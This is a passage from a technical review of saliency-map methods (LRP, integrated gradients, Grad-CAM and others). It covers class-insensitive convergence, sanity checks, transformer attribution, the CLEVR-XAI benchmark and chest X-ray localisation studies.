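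The maps converge because each multiplication can only mix the matrix's columns, (2, 1) and (1, 2), in non-negative amounts. Any result must lie between these two directions, and the next multiplication narrows the range again. Sixt and colleagues prove that multiplying a sequence of non-negative matrices always converges to a single direction if the matrices approach a limit with no column of zeros and no two columns at right angles. The starting scores can then change only the overall strength of the map, and rescaling the map for display removes that difference. The common direction depends on the image and the lower layers, so in a real network both maps might favour the cat.

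Sixt and colleagues measured this effect by replacing the scores in a late layer with two different sets of random numbers and passing each set down to the earlier layers. They computed the cosine similarity of the two results, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. They used 200 images on each of three networks: VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small six-layer network. Nearly all the methods with modified backward rules reached a similarity of at least 0.99. Even on the six-layer network, the median for the α1β0 rule was above 0.999999.

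Scores converge more slowly in convolutional layers than in fully connected ones, because convolutional layers pass scores only between nearby positions. Filters that cover a single position don't mix image positions, so the scores converge separately at each one.

### Why DeepLIFT escapes, and which LRP rules do

Negative entries can keep the maps different, but they don't always. With the matrix [[2, −1], [1, 2]], five multiplications turn (1, 0) into (−38, 41) and (0, 1) into (−41, −38), which are still at right angles. With [[2, −1], [−1, 2]], the same two vectors become (122, −121) and (−121, 122), so the two maps have nearly the same pattern with opposite signs. Sixt and colleagues saw such a reversal in PatternAttribution when they randomised the last layer.

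DeepLIFT, in the form Sixt and colleagues analysed, passes down positive and negative scores separately, but negative weights move scores from one group to the other. When they removed this exchange, DeepLIFT converged too. The ε rule does not converge because it amounts to gradient×input in a ReLU network, and the gradient's matrices contain weights of both signs.

| Method | Do the maps converge? |
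|---|---|
| Gradient×input, LRP with the ε rule | no |
| DeepLIFT | no |
| LRP with the α1β0 rule, deep Taylor decomposition | yes |
| LRP with α = 2, β = 1 | yes |
| LRP with α = 5, β = 4 | less on VGG-16, considerably on ResNet-50 |
| PatternNet, PatternAttribution | yes |

The β values in the table follow the convention α − β = 1. A higher β introduces more negative scores, but the maps are rather noisy at α = 5.

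Convergence to a single direction may even have helped PatternNet and PatternAttribution do so well on the exclusive-or images of XAI-TRIS, where the two shapes stayed in the same positions. PatternNet is meant to recover the signal in the data, so Sixt and colleagues note that a single direction might be what its users want.

Users of LRP often mix rules, with the ε rule in the final fully connected layers and an αβ rule in the convolutional layers below. These mixed maps do change on VGG-16 when the last layers are random, but Sixt and colleagues found that the change is mostly in the strength of whole areas. The detail within each area still comes from the lower layers. Such a map might show which of two well-separated objects matters, but not which part of the object. This fits the good scores on grids of photographs, where a method only has to find the right tile. Mixing rules doesn't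 solve the problem on ResNet-50, which has only one fully connected layer and averages over all positions just before it.

Another remedy, contrastive LRP, subtracts a map for all the other classes. In the cat and dog example, (122, 121) − (121, 122) leaves (1, −1), which is positive for the cat and negative for the dog. But this result depends on a difference of less than half a per cent of the total score. Sixt and colleagues also object that the convergence remains.

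### A cat and a dog in one photograph

As a result, maps for different classes can be nearly identical even when an image contains several objects. Sixt and colleagues drew α1β0 maps on VGG-16 for the classes "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel", using one photograph. After they scaled both maps to run from 0 to 1, the absolute differences between them summed to 0.000371.

Such a map can't show which object the score for the chosen class depends on. In the photograph with a bat, a hitter and a glove, it would mark whatever the lower layers respond to, and the map for "glove" would look the same as the map for "bat". A developer who requests only one of them would have no reason to suspect a problem, especially if the object she expected is prominent. She can check by requesting a map for a second class in the picture.

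Sixt and colleagues made this check systematically by comparing the map of the correct class with that of a random class. They used SSIM, a measure of visual similarity that is 1 for identical images. The converging methods scored very close to 1, and the others between 0.4 and 0.8. Sixt and colleagues suggest that researchers overlooked the problem because common test images contain only one kind of object and it is easy to blame the network for a strange map. The problem may vary between networks, since Arras and colleagues did not find it in a 12-layer network that answers questions about several objects.

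### Is randomising the weights a fair test?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that guided backpropagation failed the sanity checks partly because of the images. An MNIST image contains nothing but a digit. A random network's map and a correct map of a trained network would probably both mark the digit, so their similarity isn't evidence against the method.

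They therefore designed tasks in which a correct map has to leave something out. In one, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to images of digits, then trained one network to name the shape and another to name the digit. In another, each image combined two photographs, one from a group of classes that determined the label, such as an espresso, and one from a second group, such as a baboon. In the examples they show, guided backpropagation marked the relevant object and gave clearly different maps for random networks.

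These results are compatible with the earlier failures. Each of these networks can ignore one of the objects for every label, so its convolutional layers can learn to filter that object out. Guided backpropagation then redraws only what remains. An ordinary classifier has to recognise both cats and dogs, so its lower layers must preserve information about both. Yona and Greenfeld compare networks trained on different tasks, which doesn't test whether one network's map changes with the chosen class.

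In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022), Binder, Weber and colleagues, several of whom invented LRP, question the randomisation test. They blurred the 30 squares of a photograph that a saliency map scored highest and measured how far the class score fell. It fell clearly further with guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP than with the gradient, gradient×input and integrated gradients. The randomisation test ranks these two groups in the opposite order.

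Raw gradients do well on this test partly because they resemble noise. The test uses SSIM to compare the maps from before and after the layers are replaced, and low similarity counts as a good result. SSIM depends partly on how closely the values in two maps rise and fall together. In two unrelated noise patterns they don't, so a method that returned fresh noise each time would get an excellent result.

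The other reason is that randomising the top of a network leaves the bottom unchanged. If the lower layers don't respond to the grass in a photograph, no layer above them can depend on it, and a correct map must leave the grass uncoloured both before and after randomisation. Strong signals also tend to stay important after randomisation. Suppose one group of neurons has signals ten times as strong as another group of the same size, and random weights give the strong group a positive total. The weak group then contributes more than the strong group only about 3 per cent of the time.

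Some networks also have connections that bypass a layer. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of a ResNet-34, the class scores remained strongly correlated with the original ones, so a map that hardly changed was right in this case. They conclude that the test can show whether a method responds to randomisation at all, but shouldn't be used to rank methods that do.

These are good reasons not to treat the map that changes most as the best one, but they don't explain why the maps for a cat and a dog are almost identical on an intact network whose lower layers respond to both. The blurring test can't settle that question either. It uses ImageNet photographs, which usually contain one main object, so a map that outlines this object for every class could still score well on it.

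### How scores get lost in transformers

Sixt and colleagues studied convolutional networks, but scores can also disappear or grow in vision transformers as they are passed back toward the input. A transformer divides the image into patches, and its attention layers let each patch collect information from the others. Attention weights determine how much each patch contributes. The layers multiply these weights by the information from the patches, and both depend on the image.

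*LibraGrad* (Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar, 2024) traces the effect of such operations on gradient×input. The scores for a product add up to twice the output, as in the hand calculation with two patches, while those for a division can add up to zero. LayerNorm, a standard part of transformers, subtracts the mean from each number in a list and divides by the standard deviation. It turns both (3, 1) and (6, 2) into (1, −1). Since scaling all the inputs doesn't change the output, the gradient×input scores must sum to zero.

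LibraGrad corrects the backward pass without changing the predictions. It treats the standard deviation as a constant, so the scores for LayerNorm's first output in this example become 1.5 and −0.5, which sum to 1. It also treats attention weights as constants and halves the gradients where two branches are multiplied together.

Mehri and colleagues tested this by covering image regions in order of saliency, highest first. A random order scores 26.9, and higher is better. FullGrad+, which sums gradient×input over all layers and biases, improved from 48.1 to 62.8. Gradient×input alone rose only from 37.0 to 38.1, and on X-ray images it fell from 25.5 to 21.6, so the paper's claim of a universal improvement is too strong. The paper also shows maps that separate two animals in one photograph, but only as examples.

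A region may matter only because it directs attention towards or away from another, much as the larger box in TextBox determines whether the letter counts. Treating attention weights as constant leaves this influence out of the map. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat et al., 2024) extends LRP to pass scores through the calculation of the attention weights as well, and reports more faithful maps than earlier methods gave on vision transformers and several language models.

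Earlier versions of LRP for transformers also lost scores in simpler ways. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that early programs used LRP rules only inside the attention blocks and left out the ordinary layers between them. *Revisiting LRP* (Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues, 2025) describes another loss, which involves position. A transformer needs numbers that encode where each patch is, and often adds them to the numbers for the patch's content. If the content supplies 3 and the position 1, a quarter of the score belongs to the position. Earlier methods, including AttnLRP, discarded that share, while Bakish and colleagues add it back to the patch. Their final map keeps only positive scores, however, so it can't show evidence against a class.

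Many newer transformers also merge patches or restrict attention to small windows. *HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026) found that AttnLRP has no rules for some of these steps. If a program uses plain gradients there instead, the total score can drop to exactly zero deep in the network or grow several times too large. The maps may still localise well, because a map whose scores sum to zero can still give the right pixels the highest scores.

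HiLRP reduces these architectures to four kinds of operation, each with a rule that preserves the total score. State-space models, which combine patches by a different mechanism, would need a fifth. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) goes further by attaching LRP rules to the individual operations that a deep-learning library records during the forward pass.

Conserving the total relevance doesn't prevent convergence, as the cat and dog example shows. Nishankar and colleagues treat conservation as a main criterion of a valid map. They themselves use the α1β0 rule where the network reduces its resolution, though a few such steps may do little harm.

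### Tuned LRP against plain gradients

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) compares methods on a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, using 565 ImageNet photographs with outlined objects. The researchers gave each adjustable method the settings that localised best on 50 other photographs. The second measure in the table removes the highest-scoring pixels first and tracks the output over the first 20 per cent of removals, so a lower score is better.

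| Method | Mass accuracy | Output while removing pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.411 | 8.08 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.517 | 7.02 |
| LRP, γ rule | 0.644 | 6.64 |
| AttnLRP | 0.644 | 6.43 |
| The paper's own method | 0.711 | 7.48 |

Both versions of LRP beat the gradient at localisation and in the pixel-removal test, so their advantage extends beyond outlining objects. The paper's own method, an adaptation of LRP, localised best but did worse than LRP when pixels were removed. However, as in the tests of PatternLocal, the tuning relied on known regions, and the gradient had no settings to tune.

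The chosen setting for the γ rule was γ = 2. For the neuron ReLU(3x₁ − 2x₂) with both inputs at 1, this gives scores of 1.29 and −0.29, close to the 1 and 0 that the α1β0 rule gives. Tuning for localisation can therefore favour rules that suppress negative scores, and these rules are the most likely to converge.

*Playing the Network Backward* also repeats the randomisation test. Before tuning, its own method corresponds to LRP with α = 2 and β = 1, adapted to transformers. On ViT-B/16, the rank correlation between this method's maps before and after full randomisation had a magnitude of 0.454, the highest of all the methods. On VGG-16, the figure for LRP with the ε rule was 0.341. The researchers then compared the routes that scores take down through the network. For their method, the routes in the trained and randomised networks differed about as much as those in two random networks, even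 where the maps looked alike. Someone looking only at the heat maps would therefore have missed much of the change in the calculation.

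## Questions about several objects: where the methods do well

In the CLEVR-XAI benchmark, Arras and colleagues (2022) ask a network many questions about the same picture. Each question makes a different object relevant, so a good saliency map has to highlight a different object each time. Several methods did this well. The study is the strongest evidence in favour of saliency methods.

### A network that answers questions about a scene

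Each of the 10,000 pictures is a computer-rendered scene with 3 to 10 spheres, cubes and cylinders on a plain grey surface. The objects come in two sizes, two materials and eight colours, and they often stand close together or partly hide one another.

Arras and colleagues trained a Relation Network on about 700,000 questions from CLEVR, an older dataset of such scenes. Four convolutional layers first reduce the picture to a small grid of positions, while another part of the network turns the question into a list of numbers. The network attaches these numbers to every pair of grid positions and passes each combination through four fully connected layers. It adds up the results for all pairs, and three more layers use the sum to choose one of 28 possible answers.

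The question therefore affects how the network processes each part of the picture, whereas an ordinary image classifier computes the same internal signals whichever class the user asks about.

The network correctly answers 98.2 per cent of the 39,761 simple questions, which are about one property of one object, such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?". It gets 93.3 per cent of the 100,000 complex questions right. These involve positions, comparisons and counting.

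### Which objects the answer depends on

CLEVR generates each question from a short program that also computes the correct answer. Each step selects objects or reads a property. For a simple question, the ground truth is the one object the program ends up with.

A complex question can take up to 24 steps, and people can disagree about which of the selected objects are relevant. Arras and colleagues therefore use four masks, each wider than the last. In one of their examples, the program selects the shiny objects, picks out the only sphere among them and then looks for other objects of the same size:

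| Mask | Objects in the example | Average number of objects |
|---|---|---|
| Unique | the small brown sphere | 2.0 |
| Unique First-non-empty | also the three other small objects | 2.5 |
| Union | also a large purple cylinder, because it is shiny | 4.8 |
| All Objects | every object in the scene | 6.5 |

The narrowest mask contains only objects that the program had to identify individually, so it can leave out objects that the answer depends on. For "Is there a cube to the left of the red sphere?", it contains the sphere but not the cube. The Union mask can be too wide because it includes objects that the program selected at an early step and then discarded.

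### Most of the score falls on the right objects

The table shows average mass accuracy. For comparison, the last row gives the value for a map that colours all objects evenly, whatever the question. This value is calculated from the average mask sizes.

| Method | Simple questions | Complex, Unique | Complex, First-non-empty | Complex, Union | Complex, All Objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
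| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Gradient×input | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| Deconvnet | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| All objects coloured evenly | about 0.16 | about 0.32 | about 0.39 | about 0.74 | 1 |

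LRP and integrated gradients score far above the last row on simple questions and on the two narrowest masks. A method that only outlines objects couldn't score this high, so both must respond to the question. On the Union mask, SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation score below the last row, so scores on the wide masks are weak evidence of whether a method picks the right objects. The study doesn't include DeepLIFT or DeepSHAP.

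The averages leave out all questions that involve counting, because the network answers only 72 to 93 per cent of them correctly, depending on the type. They also leave out wrong answers, and questions about whether an object exists if the answer is "no". The excluded counting questions, including comparisons of two counts, make up a third of the complex set and depend on the most objects at once. The study therefore can't show how the methods handle them.

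Results for single pictures vary a lot. The network answered one question about the material of a large ball correctly and with very high confidence. For that answer, LRP put 98 per cent of the score on the ball, integrated gradients 80 per cent and SmoothGrad 3 per cent.

Arras and colleagues' second measure, rank accuracy, can help show whether a map leaves out a relevant object, which mass accuracy can't. If the relevant objects cover K pixels, rank accuracy is the share of the K highest-scoring pixels that lie on those objects. A map that marks only one of two equally large objects would normally score at most about 0.5.

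| Method | Rank accuracy, simple questions | Rank accuracy, complex questions, Unique mask |
|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.49 | 0.33 |

LRP's 0.64 suggests that it doesn't usually leave out an object, although it may give the second one only a weak score. It's unclear whether integrated gradients and guided backpropagation usually leave one out, because their figures are hardly lower than for a single object but aren't above 0.5.

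### Grey or black: the choice of reference image

Arras and colleagues tried three reference images for integrated gradients. A plain grey image with the average colour of the training pictures worked best, and the average of all training pictures was nearly as good. Mass accuracy on simple questions fell from 0.71 to 0.27 with a black image, which Sundararajan and colleagues had used.

The grey background probably explains most of this. Its pixels hardly differ from a grey reference, so integrated gradients gives them almost no score whatever the network does, whereas they all differ from a black reference and can receive part of the score. The black background gave the method the same advantage in TextBox. But with a grey reference, a grey cube would also get a low score, even if the question were about that cube.

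The problem goes beyond grey scenes. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, trained a network on handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. They then subtracted 1 from every pixel and changed the biases in the first layer to compensate. If m is the shift and w the weights of a first-layer neuron, the new bias is

b₂ = b₁ − w·m

The neuron then computes w·(x + m) + b₁ − w·m = w·x + b₁, exactly as before. Both networks give the same output for every digit, and only the number code for brightness differs. A single pixel with a weight of 2 and no bias shows what happens to the scores:

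| | Code from 0 to 1 | Code from −1 to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the pixel | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| Output | 2·0.8 = 1.6 | 2·(−0.2) + 2 = 1.6 |
| Gradient | 2 | 2 |
| Gradient×input | 1.6 | −0.4 |
| Integrated gradients, reference 0 | 1.6 | −0.4 |
| Integrated gradients, black reference | 1.6 | 1.6 |

A reference of 0 is black in the first code but white in the second. In the experiment, the maps from the gradient and guided backpropagation stayed the same, while those from gradient×input, LRP and integrated gradients with a reference of 0 changed. SmoothGrad behaved like whichever method it averaged.

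Kindermans and colleagues also used a different shift for each pixel. To make the gradient×input map of a digit show a hand-drawn cat, they set each pixel's shift to the desired score divided by the gradient, minus the pixel's value. In the example above, a desired score of 1 requires a shift of 1/2 − 0.8 = −0.3. They limited the shifts to 0.3 in either direction to keep the digit visible. The cat appeared in the maps from gradient×input, LRP and integrated gradients, this time even with a black reference. PatternAttribution was unaffected because it relies on how pixels vary across the data, which doesn't change when every image is shifted in the same way.

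A user of integrated gradients can undo any such shift by applying it to the reference image too, which keeps the difference between image and reference the same. But the user has to know about the shift, and still has to choose which reference to start from. Kindermans and colleagues show that two plausible references can produce quite different maps of the same photograph.

### Settings chosen with the ground truth at hand

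Arras and colleagues chose the reference image, like many other settings, by testing alternatives on the simple questions and keeping the one with the highest accuracy.

| Method | Best setting | Effect of other settings |
|---|---|---|
| LRP | α1β0 rule, with a special rule for the first layer | α1β0 in every layer: 0.80 instead of 0.85; ε rule in every layer: very poor |
| SmoothGrad | 300 noisy copies, noise of 5 per cent of the pixel range | at most 100 copies and noise of at least 10 per cent: lower by at least 0.10 |
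| Guided backpropagation | modified rule at every ReLU | only in the convolutional layers: lower by about 0.10 |
| Deconvnet | modified rule only in the convolutional layers | at every ReLU: near 0 |

With the usual 50 copies and 10 to 20 per cent noise, SmoothGrad would have been little better than the plain gradient here and would have needed many times the computation.

An ordinary user can't choose settings this way. Arras and colleagues acknowledge this and think an ideal method would have no settings. Their scores for simple questions also come from the same questions they used for tuning. The complex questions are a fairer test because the settings were already fixed, but the pictures and the network were the same.

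Tuning gave some methods more chances to do well than others. SmoothGrad had 800 combinations of settings, including ten ways of merging the scores for red, green and blue into one score per pixel, while the gradient method had 20 combinations.

For mass accuracy, the best ways of merging all squared the scores, which makes strong scores count for much more than weak ones. For the gradient and SmoothGrad, the best variants also squared the gradient beforehand, so large gradients entered the result in the fourth power. Suppose the relevant object has 100 pixels with a gradient of 3, and the other objects have 500 pixels with a gradient of 1:

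| Treatment | Relevant object | Other objects | Mass accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| not squared | 300 | 500 | 0.38 |
| squared once | 900 | 500 | 0.64 |
| squared twice | 8,100 | 500 | 0.94 |

The same map can therefore pass or fail a limit of 0.5 depending on this step. Rank accuracy is safer in this respect because squaring doesn't change the order of the pixels. LRP also has the highest rank accuracy.

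Wojciech Samek, one of the study's three authors, is also one of LRP's inventors. In BIFOLD's *Benchmarking neural network explanations*, a news item from his Berlin research institute, he says the team was "extremely happy" that LRP was among the best methods. His connection to LRP doesn't make the result wrong, since all methods went through the same kind of tuning, but it does make an independent repetition more valuable. On *CLEVR-XAI*, the benchmark's code page, Arras, Osman and Samek released the dataset and the code that scores a map, but at first only promised the code that had produced the maps.

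In a ten-item checklist, Sarpong and Commey ask researchers to report enough detail for someone else to reproduce a map from the same image and network. For integrated gradients on these scenes, the report must include the reference image, which accounts for a difference of 0.44 in mass accuracy. Good settings may not carry over to other data. *Unpacking the Evaluators* (2026) compared 15 methods, and some produced a different type of map depending on the data and the task.

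### Does the network use the objects in the program?

The masks show which objects the program needs, but the network may reach its answer in another way. Arras and colleagues give shadows as an example, since the network could recognise a shape from its shadow, which lies outside every mask.

They therefore looked separately at questions about colour, because an object's colour is visible only on the object itself. Mass accuracy for these questions was 0.87 for LRP, 0.70 for integrated gradients, 0.64 for guided backpropagation and 0.55 for SmoothGrad, much the same as for simple questions in general. This is good evidence that the target object matters, but the network may also use other objects, for instance to identify the target.

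The maps themselves offer some support. LRP does not use the program, so if most of its score falls on the one tiny cyan sphere, some part of the network must have singled out that sphere.

The maps also appear to distinguish two kinds of mistake. When asked for the colour of a yellow rubber ball, the network answered "brown". Every method put almost none of the score on the ball, and Arras and colleagues conclude that the network had used a small brown cylinder instead. In the other case, the network called a small red ball brown. LRP put 88 per cent of the score on that ball, so the network had apparently found the right object but got its colour wrong. Recolouring the cylinder and repeating the first question would have tested whether the network had used the cylinder.

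Mouselinos, Michalewski and Malinowski (2022) give a reason for caution in *Measuring CLEVRness*, where they report that question-answering networks with near-human scores are easy to fool by moving the objects in a scene. They trained a model to move the objects so that a network would change its answer. After each move, they reran the question's program and rejected the new scene if the correct answer had changed. A network that followed the program would therefore not be fooled. They tested seven networks, including a Relation Network with 93.2 per cent accuracy. The moved objects could include the relevant ones, so the result doesn't show that the networks relied on irrelevant objects.

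Kim and colleagues' stricter check, which changes a single object, is also possible with CLEVR scenes because a computer can render them again with one object removed.

### Later tests on the same scenes

Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues (2022), in *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search*, used CLEVR-XAI to study a problem with LRP. Merging each batch normalisation layer with a neighbouring layer changes LRP's map, even though it doesn't change any of the network's outputs.

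With merged layers, LRP reached a mass accuracy of 0.83 on simple questions and 0.86 on complex ones with the Union mask, compared with 0.85 and 0.91 in the original study. Merging raised rank accuracy on complex questions from 0.54 to 0.63 and left it at 0.70 on simple ones. The repetition isn't independent, since Samek co-authored both studies and both used the same type of network and the same LRP rules.

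Pahde and colleagues also compared the map for the network's answer with the map for another answer chosen at random. On both sets of questions, the similarity score was between 0.98 and 1.00 for LRP and for the α1β0 rule applied in every layer. If the network answers "metal", the map for "rubber" is therefore almost the same.

The question changes the signals inside the network, and LRP divides the score according to those signals, so the map depends on the question even if it would be the same for every answer. This helps to explain why the convergence that Sixt and colleagues proved for such rules did no visible harm in Arras and colleagues' network. The map can show which object the network used, but not which features of that object counted for "metal" and against "rubber".

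*AGOP as Explanation* (Katakam, 2026), a workshop paper, got much worse results from the same pictures. It dropped the questions and trained a ResNet-18 to decide whether most of the objects in a scene were metal or rubber, which the network did with 91.5 per cent accuracy. The ground truth was all the objects, which cover about 16 per cent of the picture.

| Map | Mass accuracy | Highest-scoring pixel on an object |
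|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.154 | 0.158 |
| Integrated gradients, black reference | 0.151 | 0.290 |
| Gradient | 0.162 | 0.282 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.169 | 0.108 |

By mass accuracy, all three methods were about as good as chance. The black reference may explain this for integrated gradients, since that reference also did badly on these grey scenes in the original study, but it doesn't explain the results for the gradient or SmoothGrad. Not squaring the scores may also have contributed, and so may the network. When Katakam removed pixels in the order of their scores, the output fell no faster for integrated gradients than for a random order, so either the maps were wrong or the output depended on information spread widely over the picture. The paper shows that the original result may not hold for every network trained on these scenes, but it doesn't refute that result.

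The Relation Network processes its picture with convolutional layers. According to *Does Explainability Transfer?*, most of the evidence on saliency methods also comes from networks with such layers. Large vision-language models have since become the standard way to answer questions about images, and integrated gradients performed poorly on them in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (2026).

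### Why letters and boxes led to the opposite verdict

Kim and colleagues found that every method got worse once several objects mattered. In CLEVR-XAI, LRP and integrated gradients lost only 0.03 and 0.04 between simple questions and the narrowest mask for complex ones. The two studies differ in almost every part of their design:

| | Letters and boxes | CLEVR-XAI |
|---|---|---|
| What makes an object relevant | the other objects in the image | the question, sometimes together with other objects |
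| Check on the network | outputs for images that differ in one object | share of correct answers, plus the colour questions |
| Settings of the methods | no search | best of many, judged by the ground truth |
| Background | black | grey |
| Scores | normalised, otherwise raw | squared |
| Images | every combination with a relevant object | correct answers only, no counting |
| Main results | averages and worst combinations | averages |

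LRP with the ε rule was among the better methods on letters and boxes, but it did very poorly on the rendered scenes because their background is grey. Both LRP-ε and gradient×input work better when the background is black. Arras and colleagues expect that gradient×input would have done better on the scenes if they had shifted the pixel values so that the background was near 0.

Both studies gave integrated gradients a suitable reference image, black for black backgrounds and grey for grey ones, so the reference can't explain why the method looked so much better in one of them. Squaring is a more likely reason. On letters and boxes, integrated gradients already averaged about 0.5 under the combined rules before squaring, and squaring could raise a map's score well above that if the relevant object has the strongest pixels. It would make the worst cases worse, because the irrelevant letter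 has the stronger score in those.

The tasks also differ in how the network handles irrelevant objects. In the letters-and-boxes task, it sometimes has to override the evidence from a B when it finds the larger box. In the question task, the network receives the question before it combines information from different positions, so when asked about a tiny cyan sphere, it can disregard a metal cube from the start. This leaves less evidence about the cube for a map to highlight.

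Some complex questions resemble the switch rules. In "What colour is the cube to the left of the sphere?", the position of the sphere determines which cube matters. The small loss on complex questions suggests that LRP can handle such cases, although the narrowest mask covers about twice as many pixels as a single object, so it is easier to hit.

The two studies differ in so many ways at once that we can't tell how much each difference contributes. Running the letters and boxes again with tuned settings and squared scores would separate the effect of the scoring from that of the task. Until then, a developer can't just copy the best settings from one study, because the ε rule did well on one set of images and was among the worst choices on the other.

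## Chest X-rays and other medical images

Researchers usually take radiologists' outlines as the ground truth for X-rays because an X-ray, unlike a rendered scene, doesn't come with a program that lists the objects an answer depends on. For CheXlocalize, a 2022 study whose outlines are still in use, two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding in a test set of 668 chest X-rays. Three other radiologists separately outlined the same findings to measure how closely a person can match the first two.

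The study tested seven methods on DenseNet121, a convolutional network: Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Eigen-CAM, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, LRP and occlusion. It tested only Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and integrated gradients on ResNet152 and Inception-v4 as well. It scored the saliency maps with intersection-over-union and the pointing game, and its main comparison left out findings that the network had missed.

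All seven methods located the findings significantly worse than the three radiologists did. Grad-CAM on DenseNet121 was generally the best combination, ahead of integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and LRP. This is how it compared with the radiologists:

| Finding | Intersection-over-union | Pointing game |
|---|---|---|
| Lung lesion (a nodule or mass) | 76 per cent lower | 66 per cent lower |
| Consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid) | 128 per cent higher | not significantly higher |
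| Average of all ten | 24 per cent lower | 29 per cent lower |

The network was excellent at detecting support devices such as pacemakers and tubes (0.969, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing), but Grad-CAM's maps located them poorly. The maps' overlap with the outlined devices was 0.163, and their strongest pixel fell on a device in 36 per cent of cases.

The researchers suspect that Grad-CAM's coarse grid is partly to blame, since software must enlarge its 14×14 values to fit an X-ray about 2,000 pixels wide. That can't explain the results of integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and LRP, which score individual pixels. Graininess doesn't obviously explain them either, because the researchers blurred these three methods' maps before measuring overlap, using a blurring window whose size they tuned on separate images.

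### Size, shape, confidence and position

Grad-CAM did better on large findings and worse on long or irregular ones. In separate linear fits, its overlap rose by 0.57 from the smallest to the largest examples of a finding and fell by 0.43 from the least to the most elongated. When a finding appeared in several places, Grad-CAM often highlighted one large area covering them all, although the number of places had no significant effect on its scores.

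Overlap was also higher when the network was more confident. The rank correlation was 0.29 over all findings and 0.69 for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). Part of this correlation comes from the scoring, because the researchers blanked the map when the network's probability was below a chosen threshold, which gave findings the network missed an overlap of zero. In the pointing game, which used only detected findings, confidence correlated with better maps for only four of the ten findings.

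Many findings also tend to appear in the same part of every chest X-ray, so a map can score well by marking that part. To measure this, *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (Qiu, 2026) compared a box around the strongest area of each map with boxes of the same size that were shifted, placed at random or centred on the image. A box counted as correct if at least a tenth of its area lay inside the radiologists' box.

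On the CheXlocalize images, Grad-CAM's boxes were correct 59.8 per cent of the time, averaged over findings, compared with 60.6 per cent for the best of the moved boxes. Grad-CAM clearly beat the moved boxes on only two of eight findings. The three radiologists' own outlines passed the same test on four to seven of the seven or eight findings, depending on how Qiu set up the comparison, so the test isn't impossible. The study doesn't cover integrated gradients, LRP or DeepLIFT, so it doesn't show how much of their scores comes from position.

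### An enlarged heart

On another set of X-rays, ChestX-ray14, the moved boxes for an enlarged heart were correct every time. The heart is always in roughly the same place, so a map can get a perfect score for this finding without using the network.

The finding also depends on the width of the chest. Radiologists commonly divide the greatest width of the heart by the greatest inner width of the chest, and in adults they consider the heart enlarged if the ratio is above about 0.5. A heart 15 cm wide is enlarged in a chest 28 cm wide (0.54) but not in one 32 cm wide (0.47).

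If a network followed this rule, a correct map would mark the left and right borders of the heart and the inner chest wall on both sides. The signs would differ, because a wider heart counts for the finding and a wider chest counts against it. Treating the two widths as the inputs, gradient×input gives

heart: 15 · (1/28) = 0.54, chest: 28 · (−15/28²) = −0.54

Grad-CAM keeps only positive values, so it would drop the negative values on the chest wall. It would then score higher against a radiologist's outline of the heart. If we ignore the signs, the correct map has a mass accuracy of 0.5 against this outline, while a map of the heart alone gets 1.

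However, a trained network may not follow this rule. X-rays show most chests at a similar scale, so the network could instead use the heart's width in pixels, or its shape. In that case, the map shouldn't highlight the chest wall. To find out, a researcher would need more than outlines, and could widen the chest in an image without changing the heart to see whether the output falls.

Papers still treat a highlighted heart as confirmation that a classifier uses the right evidence. *PulmoSight-XAI* (2026) applied seven methods, including guided backpropagation and integrated gradients, to an X-ray classifier. The gradient-based maps highlighted the heart for cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), and the paper concludes from such maps that the predictions rest on relevant anatomy and not on quirks of the dataset. But a network that ignores chest width, which is used to judge whether the heart is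 enlarged, could produce the same map, as could a method that highlights the middle of any X-ray.

### Is the map wrong, or did the network look elsewhere?

As its researchers acknowledge, CheXlocalize can't show whether a map that misses the radiologists' outline is wrong or the network relied on different evidence. For example, a network might recognise a pacemaker from a short piece of wire, and a faithful map would then miss most of the outlined device.

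Hiding parts of the image helps to tell these cases apart. Suppose a map marks a region outside the outline and leaves the outlined lesion blank. An evaluator can hide each of the two regions in turn:

| Hiding the lesion | Hiding the marked region | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| output falls | no change | the map is wrong |
| no change | output falls | the map is right and the network looked elsewhere |
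| output falls | output falls | the network uses both, and the map leaves one out |
| no change | no change | undecided |

The result in the last row can occur when either region alone is enough to produce the answer. If there is fluid on both sides of the chest, hiding one side may leave the answer unchanged because the other is still visible. The evaluator then has to hide both together.

*Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* used edits of this kind to choose its test cases. The models answer written questions such as whether an X-ray shows a certain disease. The researchers kept a case only if the model answered correctly, if its answer flipped when an image editor removed the disease from the experts' box, and if editing everything outside the box changed nothing. That left 1,880 cases across six models in which the box demonstrably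 mattered. The table gives intersection-over-union in per cent, for boxes drawn around the strongest part of each map, on X-rays from three datasets:

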